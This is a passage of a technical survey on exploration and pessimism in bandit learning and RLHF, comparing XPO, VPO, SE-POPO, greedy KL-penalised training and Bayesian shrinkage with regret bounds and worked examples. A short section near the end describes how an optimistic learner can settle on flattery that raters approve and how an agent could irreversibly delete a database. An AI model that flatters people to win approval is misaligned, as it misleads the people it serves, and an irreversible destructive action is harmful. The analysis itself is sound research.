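Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for the special case where the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome through linear equations. Its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Small changes to these conditions make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. For example, if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex (the shape formed by probabilities over a finite list), it is hard to find the action with the best worst case even when the true hypothesis is known. In another example, finding that action is easy when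 the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

The efficient algorithm combines pessimism with optimism. It scores each action by its worst possible outcome, but starts by assuming a narrow range of possible outcomes, so every worst case looks good. It tries the action with the best worst case. If the average result falls outside the assumed range, it widens the range and chooses again.

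## The case for optimism while feedback is still arriving

Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm can start from optimistic assumptions because each trial tests them. The same is true of any system that keeps receiving feedback. If the system overestimates an action's reward, taking the action produces data that correct the estimate. An underestimate is harder to correct, because a system that avoids an action learns nothing more about it.

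Lai and Robbins based a rule on this asymmetry in 1985. In each round, the system takes the action with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the action's estimated reward plus a margin for uncertainty.

### Six rounds of an optimistic rule

Suppose a system can answer a certain kind of request in three styles. Raters have approved 15 of 25 answers in style A, rejected the only answer in style B and approved the only answer in style C. The true approval rates, which the system does not know, are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. With the margin $1/\sqrt n$ used earlier, the upper bounds might develop like this:

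| Round | A | B | C | Choice | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 | C | rejects |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.21 | C | rejects |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | B | approves |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.91 | B | approves |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 0.91 | B | rejects |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | B | approves |

Two rejections bring C's bound below B's, and the system then discovers that B is better than its first result suggested. The greedy rule would drop C after one rejection, but it would never return to B, whose average is 0, so it would keep losing 0.2 per round by using A. The pessimistic rule would choose A from the start.

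B's rewards could have been low several times in a row by chance. The standard rule therefore multiplies the margin by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds, so the bound of an action that the system has stopped choosing rises until the system tries it again.

A short argument shows why the total regret grows slowly. Let $\mu(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, $U_t(a)$ its upper bound in round $t$ and $b_t(a)$ its margin. Let $a^\star$ be the best action and $a_t$ the chosen one. If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, then

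$$\mu(a^\star) \;\le\; U_t(a^\star) \;\le\; U_t(a_t) \;\le\; \mu(a_t) + 2\,b_t(a_t).$$

The middle step holds because the rule chose the action with the highest bound. The loss in each round is therefore at most twice the margin of the *chosen* action. Pessimism's guarantee was twice the margin of the *best* action, which stays wide if the data contain little about that action. Under optimism, every choice that incurs a loss also narrows the margin that allowed the loss.

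If the margin is $c/\sqrt n$, an action chosen $N$ times contributes at most $2c\,(1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt N)$, which is less than $4c\sqrt N$. With $k$ actions and $T$ rounds, the total is largest when the choices are evenly spread, so

$$\text{total regret} \;\le\; 4c\sqrt{kT}.$$

When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, regret can grow only tenfold, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. A discovery is more valuable when more rounds remain.

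An optimism bonus must shrink at the right speed. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) study agents that receive a bonus for gaining information, which falls as $1/n$ after $n$ observations. The error of an average falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, so an unlucky start can leave the best action underrated by more than its bonus. They prove that a greedy agent with such a bonus abandons the best action with a probability that does not vanish, and its total regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes this. A bonus that shrinks too slowly also adds regret, because the agent keeps exploring after it has learned enough.

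### Good answers that the model rarely gives

In online training on human preferences, the current model usually writes the answers that raters compare, and developers update it after each round on all the comparisons so far. The only exploration comes from randomness in the model's sampling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail for a very long time.

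Suppose there are two possible answers and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.01$. The reference policy gives the better answer once in about 268,000 attempts, and that answer is worth 0.25 more than the other. A policy that always gave it would incur a penalty of $0.01 \times \log 268{,}000$, or about 0.125, leaving a net gain of about 0.125. Yet after 134,000 rounds with two samples each, there is about a 37 per cent chance that no rater has seen the better answer. In the theorem, this failure can last for a number of rounds that grows as $e^{1/(8\beta)}$, so halving $\beta$ to 0.005 raises the number from 134,000 to about 36 billion. A weak penalty would allow the model to move a long way towards the better answer, but the model can learn to do so only after sampling that answer.

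Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds one term to DPO. Define

$$m_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(m_\pi(x_i, y_i^+) - m_\pi(x_i, y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer the rater preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other one. Ordinary DPO minimises $L$, the misfit to the comparisons. In each round, XPO draws one answer from the current policy and a second, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. After the rater has chosen, it minimises

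$$L(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i).$$

The added term lowers the probability of answers that the reference policy already gives, which leaves more probability for other answers. The best policy under a KL penalty satisfies $m_\pi(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the highest penalised value any policy could reach on that prompt. If the probability of $\tilde y$ falls while its reward stays the same, the implied $V(x)$ must rise. For example, halving the probability at $\beta = 0.1$ raises $V(x)$ by 0.07. This is a form of optimism because the policy then behaves as if better answers exist, and the next comparisons test whether they do.

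The upper bound on XPO's loss shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the candidate policies. Offline guarantees depend instead on how well the actual data cover a good policy. With two possible answers, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference policy gives the better one. The added term that provides XPO's guarantee also makes the objective non-convex and so harder to optimise, and Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as $\beta$ shrinks.

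### One term with two signs

Cen and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method from the reward side. Their value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) is the method described earlier that favours high values of $J^\star(r)$ online and low values offline, with the average reward held at zero over a calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. To train a language model this way, they rewrite $J^\star$ in terms of the policy. For the best policy under $r$, the difference $r(x,y) - m_\pi(x,y)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so its average can be taken over any distribution of answers. Over $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, the reward averages to zero, which leaves

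$$J^\star(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[m_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The two training objectives are then

$$\text{online:}\quad \min_\pi\; L(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[m_\pi(x,y)\big],$$

$$\text{offline:}\quad \min_\pi\; L(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[m_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The online objective pushes the policy away from the calibration answers, and the offline one pulls it towards them. Neither needs an explicit estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to obtain for a large neural network. Cen and colleagues also show that the offline version solves a maximin problem, in which an opponent chooses the reward function but is penalised for any misfit to the data.

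Their experiments tested both pessimism and optimism. Offline, they trained three language models on multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps, while models trained with the pessimistic objective kept their gains. Online, in a simulation with ten actions, optimism produced slightly more regret over the first 100 rounds and less later. In a summarisation task, the optimistic model's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but eventually overtook it. One would expect worse early results and better later ones if the bonus causes exploration.

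### Large rewards and uninformative comparisons

Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's total regret grows as $\sqrt T$, as it does with upper confidence bounds. But their regret bound includes a factor of $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward weights. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 163,000. XPO's regret bound avoids the dependence on $1/\beta$ but still grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

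*Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a weakness of the algorithms and not just of the proofs. Raters report only which answer is better, which gives little information when one answer is much better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer 5 points better than its opponent wins 99.3 per cent of the time, and one 6 points better wins 99.8 per cent. Telling those two answers apart takes roughly 60 times as many comparisons as it would if their opponent were as good as the weaker of the two. XPO draws its second answer from the reference policy, so as the model improves, its own answer wins nearly every comparison and the model learns less from each.

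Drawing both answers from the current policy is no simple solution, because Xie and colleagues show that it can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small. Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, keeps the source of the second answer, $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, fixed for a stretch of training and then replaces it with the improved policy. It also changes the bonus from expected reward to expected wins:

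$$\max_r\; \Big\{ -\ell(r) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big] \Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the misfit and $\pi_r$ the best policy under $r$. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so very large hypothetical rewards add almost nothing. The number of comparisons required grows as the seventh power of the reward range, whereas XPO's guarantee implies growth of at least $e^{4R}$ for a range $R$. At $R = 5$, these factors are about 78,000 and 490 million. Neither describes a practical budget, but the first grows far more slowly.

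### Does the bonus explore at all?

A more basic objection comes from Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They show that adding $J^\star(r)$ to the reward-fitting objective has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Written in terms of the policy, the bonus is

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log 1 = 0,$$

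because the probabilities sum to 1. Under other penalties, such as the forward KL divergence or the Hellinger distance, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference policy. It then discourages exploration.

The algebra is right, but it leaves out Cen and colleagues' requirement that rewards average zero over $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. That requirement is the only reason $J^\star$ favors departure from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, and Li and colleagues point out that the practical version of VPO violates it. That version averages over answers that raters rejected, and the average reward of those answers need not be zero. Li and colleagues accept that XPO and VPO work in practice under a KL penalty, and show that both fit into their more general formula.

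Their condition for a true exploration bonus is that it must favour rare answers over common ones. The simplest bonus that satisfies it under a KL penalty is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

If the reference policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, moving 0.1 of the policy's probability from the common answer to the rare one raises this bonus by 0.08.

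Rarity is still only a stand-in for uncertainty, because an answer that the reference policy seldom gives would keep its bonus even after raters had judged it thousands of times. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the margin from the comparisons themselves. Their formula resembles the one that pessimistic methods use to lower doubtful scores, but it measures how well past comparisons cover the difference between two answers. The margin raises the estimated chance of winning, and it shrinks as raters compare more pairs that differ in the same ways. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an explicit margin to the fitted reward and extends the approach beyond the KL penalty.

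### How much the bonus adds

The table compares win rates, in per cent, after the last round of training. The AlpacaEval 2 rows give the benchmark's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed set of answers, and the other rows give the win rate against the starting model. The last column shows the result for SE-POPO for Chen and colleagues, and the range over three versions of the general bonus for Li and colleagues.

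| Experiment | DPO | XPO | VPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | – | – |
| Cen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.2 | – | 22.2 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 73.0 | – | 73.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | – | 40.1 |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct | 78.4 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 79.7–81.0 |
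| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 73.1 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 74.3–75.0 |

The newer methods beat DPO every time, but XPO and VPO do not. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is as large as almost any gap in the table. New feedback raised win rates much more than the bonus did. In the first of Chen and colleagues' two experiments, DPO's win rate rose from 62.4 per cent after one round to 72.4 after three, and the best bonus added another 0.9 points. XPO and SE-POPO also wrote answers about 4 per cent longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, because writing a longer answer is an easy way to make earlier answers less probable.

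On ordinary prompts, though, a model's own randomness often produces good answers, so a bonus adds little. Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test with Qwen2.5-7B. From a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, they removed the 5,000 that the model could solve within two attempts and trained it on the rest, using a program to check the answers. When given 16 attempts at each problem from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, the model solved 23.2 per cent of them at least once after training with DPO, and between 28.2 and 29.5 per cent with the three bonuses. On OlympiadBench, the share rose from 57.8 per cent with DPO to between 64.6 and 65.8 per cent with the bonuses. Although this measure rewards variety as well as accuracy, it fits the purpose of exploration, which is to find at least one right answer.

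*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model performed as well as it did with 200,000 under offline training. The team extrapolates that a million comparisons would match a billion offline.

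Their system estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on top of one reward model, and uses that estimate to choose which two answers to send to the rater. This is exploring to gain information, which is related to optimism but does not simply favour the highest upper bound. The gain can't be credited to exploration alone, because their method also updates both models after every batch, and a small positive nudge in each update prevents the collapse they saw in earlier online methods.

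### Truthful feedback and harmless trials

The self-correction in the six-round example depends on raters approving good answers more often than bad ones. If style C were flattery, with a true value of 0.2 but an approval rate of 0.9, a system following the optimistic rule would try it, receive approval and settle on it, and more rounds would narrow the margin around 0.9 instead of the true value. The theorems for XPO, VPO and SE-POPO exclude this case by assuming that raters' choices follow the true reward apart from random error.

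Most of the experiments exclude it too. In Asghari and colleagues' study, the model that supplies the feedback also measures success. Chen and colleagues defend the same arrangement as realistic because, in practice, the people who give feedback during training also judge the result. The arrangement is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy those people, but an experiment designed this way can't detect answers that please them without helping them. The AlpacaEval results are a partial check because a different model judges the answers, though it may share some of the same biases.

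The regret bound also depends on no single trial being able to do too much harm. The constant $c$ is proportional to the range of possible rewards. With ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 after 16,000 rounds. If one action could cause a loss of 1,000, the same guarantee would take 16 billion rounds, and the system might incur that loss in the first round.

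Even that calculation depends on there being a next round. In Xie and colleagues' model, every episode begins with a fresh prompt, whatever happened in the last one. This reasonably describes a rater reading two answers on a screen, but not an agent on a live system that deletes the only copy of a database. In that case the feedback arrives after the loss, and there may be no later choice for it to improve.

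## The case for acting on the best estimate without adjustment

Pessimistic rules subtract a margin from each estimate, and optimistic rules add one. Many Bayesian statisticians would do neither. If a high score is based on only four observations, they regard it as a bad estimate, and they would improve it and then maximise expected value as usual.

### Shrinking the estimate

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ of the actions and updates it on the data $D$. The best estimate of an action's value is then its posterior mean, $m_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid D]$. Let $i^\star$ be the action with the highest posterior mean. The data determine which action that is, so

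$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^\star} \mid D] = m_{i^\star}.$$

If the estimates are Bayesian posterior means based on an accurate prior, the chosen action is worth its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of estimate because it removes the optimizer's curse. Subtracting a margin as well would correct for the same noise twice.

A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a good test case. There are ten boxes of gold coins. One label is accurate and reads 50. Each of the other nine labels shows the true number of coins plus the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. These labels read 36, 37, 44, 45, 52, 53, 54, 56 and 60. The greedy rule, applied to the raw labels, selects the box marked 60.

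The nine labels themselves are enough to estimate a prior. Their mean is 48.6 and their variance is 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so the true contents seem to vary very little, with a variance of about 5. If both the contents and the noise are roughly normal, the posterior mean for the box marked 60 is

$$48.6 + \frac{5}{5 + 66.5}\,(60 - 48.6) \approx 49.4.$$

That is less than 50, so the Bayesian takes the accurately labelled box. This was the right choice, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other boxes.

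Shrinkage can raise an estimate as well as lower it, unlike a lower confidence bound. It raises the estimate for the box marked 36 to 47.7, whereas a pessimistic rule would lower it below 36. The two approaches give similar results when the prior mean is low. If most unusual answers from a language model are bad, a Bayesian will lower the estimate for an unusual answer with a high score, much as a pessimist would.

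The weak point is the prior. In the example, the estimated standard deviation of the true contents is 2.2 coins. If it were above about 3.1, the box marked 60 would have the higher posterior mean, and nine labels are far too few to tell 2.2 from 3.1. Another reader of the post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Mudd (2025) and four co-authors study online experiments in which a company uses the same trial to select a treatment and to measure its effect. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the results less sensitive to the prior. A company that runs many similar experiments can learn what a typical effect looks like, but developers have much less evidence when they need a prior for answers unlike any that raters have seen.

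### When no single prior seems justified

Some decision theorists conclude that a decision maker in this position should not use a single prior. Their best-known evidence comes from choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet wins a fixed prize.

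| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black has a probability below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3. They seem to dislike unknown probabilities in themselves, a tendency economists call *ambiguity aversion*.

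Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such preferences a formal basis in 1989. Their rule uses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected value over the set:

$$\max_{c \in C}\, \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(c,s)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every possible mix of black and yellow, the rule reproduces both of the common choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose as if following this rule for some set $\mathcal{P}$. Two of the axioms matter most here. Under *uncertainty aversion*, someone who is indifferent between two options finds a coin toss between them at least as good as either. Under *certainty independence*, mixing both options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which is better. Expected value also requires the ranking to stay the same when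 both options are mixed with any third option, including an uncertain one.

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) mention this theorem among the standard justifications for pessimism and point out that it applies only if the user's preferences satisfy the axioms. Even then, the axioms permit pessimism but don't require it. The amount of pessimism depends on the size of the set of distributions, which the axioms leave open. A set with one distribution also satisfies every axiom, and the rule is then ordinary expected value.

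A large set leads to extreme choices. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every mix, the rule prefers a prize of \$1 on red to a prize of \$1,000 on black. A large set can also make free information harmful. Suppose a gambler who follows the rule will hear whether the ball is yellow and may then switch between the two-colour bets. If it isn't yellow, the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, so the gambler switches to "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Either way, the gambler gets the payoff of "red or yellow", which the same rule ranked lower before the news. A Bayesian with one prior never faces this reversal. Defenders of the rule can reply that an agent should commit to its plan in advance, which developers can arrange by fixing the policy before deployment.

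Ellsberg's choices also show how people behave, which is weak evidence about how an AI system should behave. The box example gives a better reason to consider several priors. If the standard deviation of the true contents could be anything from 1 to 5 coins, the expected contents of the box marked 60 range from 48.7 to 51.7. Reasonable priors then lead to different choices, and a Bayesian has to pick one prior with little justification. Here a mistake costs less than two coins on average, so the arbitrary pick does little harm, but it would matter far more if a bad box could cost 1,000.

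### A family of rules from pessimism to optimism

Another way to compare the rules is to ask how much each one loses, without assuming any prior. Xiao and colleagues do this for offline learning with $k$ actions. Action $i$ has $n_i$ observations with an average of $\hat\mu_i$, and the rule chooses the action with the highest index,

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero gives the greedy rule. In the earlier example with 400 ratings of answer type A and 4 of type B, the index is $0.60 + \alpha/20$ for A and $0.75 + \alpha/2$ for B, so the rule chooses A if $\alpha$ is below $-1/3$ and B if it is above.

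Xiao and colleagues hold the numbers of observations fixed and look for the problem on which each rule does worst. Let $n_{\min}$ be the smallest of the counts, $\delta$ an error probability that the theorem sets from the counts, and $b = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ the usual width of a confidence bound. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for *every* $\alpha$ from $-b$ to $b$ the expected loss is at most

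$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}.$$

No algorithm can guarantee a loss below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. Optimistic, greedy and pessimistic choices of $\alpha$ are therefore all optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. Pessimism can fail by passing over the least-observed action when it is the best one, and optimism can fail by choosing that action when it is poor. The loss from either mistake cannot be much larger than the uncertainty about the action.

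This tie is less informative than it sounds because, with 100 actions, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only when every action has at least about 770 observations. The choice of rule also matters least in datasets with such even coverage.

### When each rule wins

The rules differ much more on particular problems. With the actions numbered from best to worst, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between action $i$ and the best action, and let $L = \log(k/\delta)$. For each rule, the expected loss is at most $\delta$ plus the minimum over $i$ of the expression below.

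| Rule | Expression | The bound is small if the data cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\Delta_i + \sqrt{8L/n_i}$ | one good action |
| Optimistic | $\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{8L/n_j}$ | every action worse than some good one |
| Greedy | $\Delta_i + \sqrt{2L/n_i} + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{2L/n_j}$ | one good action and every worse one |

For any action $i$, the greedy expression is the average of the other two, so the greedy rule is a compromise. Its bound is small only where the other two bounds are also small.

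Pessimism works well when an AI system learns from a log of software configurations that worked well, because at least one good option has plenty of data. If the log instead contains only failed repairs, optimism works better. A pessimistic system would choose the best-documented failure, while an optimistic one would try something new, and anything new is better in this case.

Which kind of dataset is more common? Xiao and colleagues answer with a counting argument. Suppose $m$ of the $k$ actions have unlimited data, the others have one observation each, and every choice of the $m$ actions is equally likely. Pessimism's bound depends on the best of the well-observed actions. The optimistic bound depends on the best action for which all worse ones are well observed. Pessimism has the smaller bound unless the $m$ well-observed actions are exactly the $m$ worst, which has a probability of

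$$\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

With two actions and one of them well observed, this is one half. With ten actions and five of them well observed, it is 1 in 252, so pessimism has the better bound more than 99 per cent of the time.

Bounds may not reflect actual losses, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. They created 100 actions with average rewards spread evenly from about 0 to 1, and ran each rule 500 times on each of four types of dataset. Pessimism did best when either the best or the tenth-best action supplied 30 per cent of the data. Optimism did best when either the best action or the ten best had almost no data and the others had equal shares. In a separate test, pessimism and optimism each won on half of the problems when there were two actions, but pessimism's share quickly approached 100 per cent as the number of actions grew.

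The counting argument assumes that how good an action is has no bearing on whether there is data about it. When competent people produce the log, good actions are more likely to have data, which strengthens the case for pessimism. This pattern does not hold for logs of failures. A developer usually knows which type of log they have, and this knowledge is better evidence than a count over all possible datasets.

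Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. For any algorithm, there is some problem on which another worst-case-optimal algorithm does better, and the ratio of their losses grows without limit as data accumulate. This ratio can be large even when both losses are too small for a developer to notice the difference. In one problem from the proof, two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0. With 100 noisy observations of each, the greedy rule picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. A rule that chooses the first action unless it trails by more than 0.1 errs about 200 times less often when the first action is better, but more often when the second is.

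To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, which is about $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ when the best action has $n_1$ observations. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the ratios for optimism and the greedy rule can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the best action is 0.1 better than its only rival and has a million observations, while the rival has one. The typical error in estimating the best action's value is about 0.001, but the greedy rule still loses at least 0.046 on average, because the rival's single observation is often high enough to make it look better.

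This restores a case for pessimism, but that case depends largely on the choice of weights. Dividing by $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ gives less weight to large losses on problems where the best action has little data, which is where pessimism does badly. Someone who expects the data to consist mostly of failures has no reason to accept those weights.

### Why a KL penalty helps the greedy rule

Xiao and colleagues study the choice of a single action with no penalty for departing from a reference policy. Developers usually train language models with such a penalty, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that it makes the greedy rule much safer. The greedy rule here fits the reward model by maximum likelihood and then uses the best KL-penalised policy for the fitted reward, with no bonus or margin. The policy still samples its answers at random.

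Recall that this policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1, both $e^{r/\beta}$ and the constant lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so the best policy $\pi_r$ for that reward satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

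Every policy that could be optimal therefore gives each answer a probability within a fixed ratio of the reference policy's. Data that cover the reference policy's answers also cover, to some degree, the answers of every such policy.

Next, let $J$ be the expected reward minus the KL penalty, $\hat r$ the fitted reward and $r$ the true one. Wu and colleagues show that the loss depends on the *square* of the error:

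$$J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_{\hat r}) \;\le\; \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big].$$

Here $\pi'$ is the best policy for some weighted average of the two rewards. The second inequality holds because $\pi'$ is also within the fixed ratio of the reference policy.

An example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the true reward of the first is 0.1 higher. If the fitted reward rates it 0.1 *lower*, a rule that always returns the top-scoring answer loses 0.1. With the penalty at $\beta = 1$, the same error shifts the probabilities only slightly. The fitted policy gives the better answer 47.5 per cent of the time instead of the ideal 52.5, and the loss is 0.005. If the fitted reward instead rates the answers as equal, the error is half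 as large and the loss is 0.00125, a quarter as much.

After $n$ comparisons, the squared error is roughly proportional to $1/n$. Offline, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a penalty. Online, the losses over $T$ rounds add up like $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T$, so total regret grows as $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. Earlier work had obtained the same rates with optimistic or pessimistic estimates, which take a lot of computation for large models.

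### The cost of a light penalty

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is the price of this result. In the offline theorem for the Bradley–Terry model, the required number of comparisons is proportional to

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}.$$

This is about 121 at $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. The two-answer example shows the same effect. At $\beta = 0.01$, the fitted policy almost always gives the worse answer, and the loss returns to nearly 0.1.

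Wu and colleagues call for further work on whether the factor is necessary. In the earlier example from Xie and colleagues, raters may not see the better answer for a very long time, which suggests that some exponential dependence is real when the model explores only through its own sampling. Wu and colleagues' simulations do not test this difficulty, because they use $\beta = 1$ and only six actions. In them, the greedy rule's regret grew at nearly the same rate as that of optimistic methods and ended slightly higher.

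Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming that the learner has an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of a known feature space. In each comparison, one answer comes from the greedy policy and the other from the exploration policy. Regret then grows as $(\log T)^2$ under a strong penalty and never faster than about $\sqrt T$ under a weak one. The result holds for many penalties besides KL. But the regret bound for a strong penalty grows at least as the fifth power of the number of features, and the method still explores through the second answer. Lee and colleagues argue that developers already get varied answers by sampling from several models or at several levels of randomness.

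A developer could also shrink the exponential factor by raising $\beta$, but that changes the goal. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) discusses this for tasks with $H$ steps, where controlling the factor requires a penalty that grows as $H^2$. A ten-step task would need a penalty about 100 times as strong as a one-step task would. The greedy rule is therefore safest when the penalty lets training change the model least. The best penalised policy is then so close to the reference policy that the reference policy may already be accurate enough without training.

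### Finding the best answer

Greedy training often works better in practice than these rates suggest. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, attributes this to the rates measuring regret under a KL penalty, which counts every error in the policy's probabilities, including how it divides probability among worse answers. But a developer who uses the reward model to select one answer only needs it to rank the best answer first.

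Kang measures the reward lost by always taking the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest. The main assumption is that, for every reward function in the model class, the best answer to each prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin. Once the errors in the fitted reward are well below that margin, the top-ranked answer is the best one and the loss is zero. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Offline, the number of comparisons needed for an expected loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Cutting the target loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number needed, whereas under a $1/\varepsilon$ rate it would multiply it by 100. Online, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long training continues.

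Kang's simulation uses six actions and a problem chosen to have a margin of at least 0.2. With $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, the loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than one proportional to $1/n$.

The online limit still contains an exponential factor, which grows at least as fast as $e^{8B/\beta}$ if rewards lie within $B$ of their average. The offline result avoids this factor because the reference policy generates all the data. The margin is also a strong assumption for language models, which can express the same good answer in many ways with almost equal rewards. Choosing a slightly worse one loses little reward, but the exponential rate is no longer guaranteed.

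The assumption that the model class contains the true reward matters more. Taking the highest-scoring answer the reference policy could produce is best-of-N sampling with unlimited N, and Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually falls as N grows. Kang's theorem rules out that decline by assumption, because with enough data, a model class that contains the true reward leaves no errors to exploit.

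## The case for minimax regret when data leave only bounds

Under partial identification, even unlimited data may only narrow a change's effect to a range that runs from a loss to a gain. There is then no best estimate for the greedy rule to use unless someone adds an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

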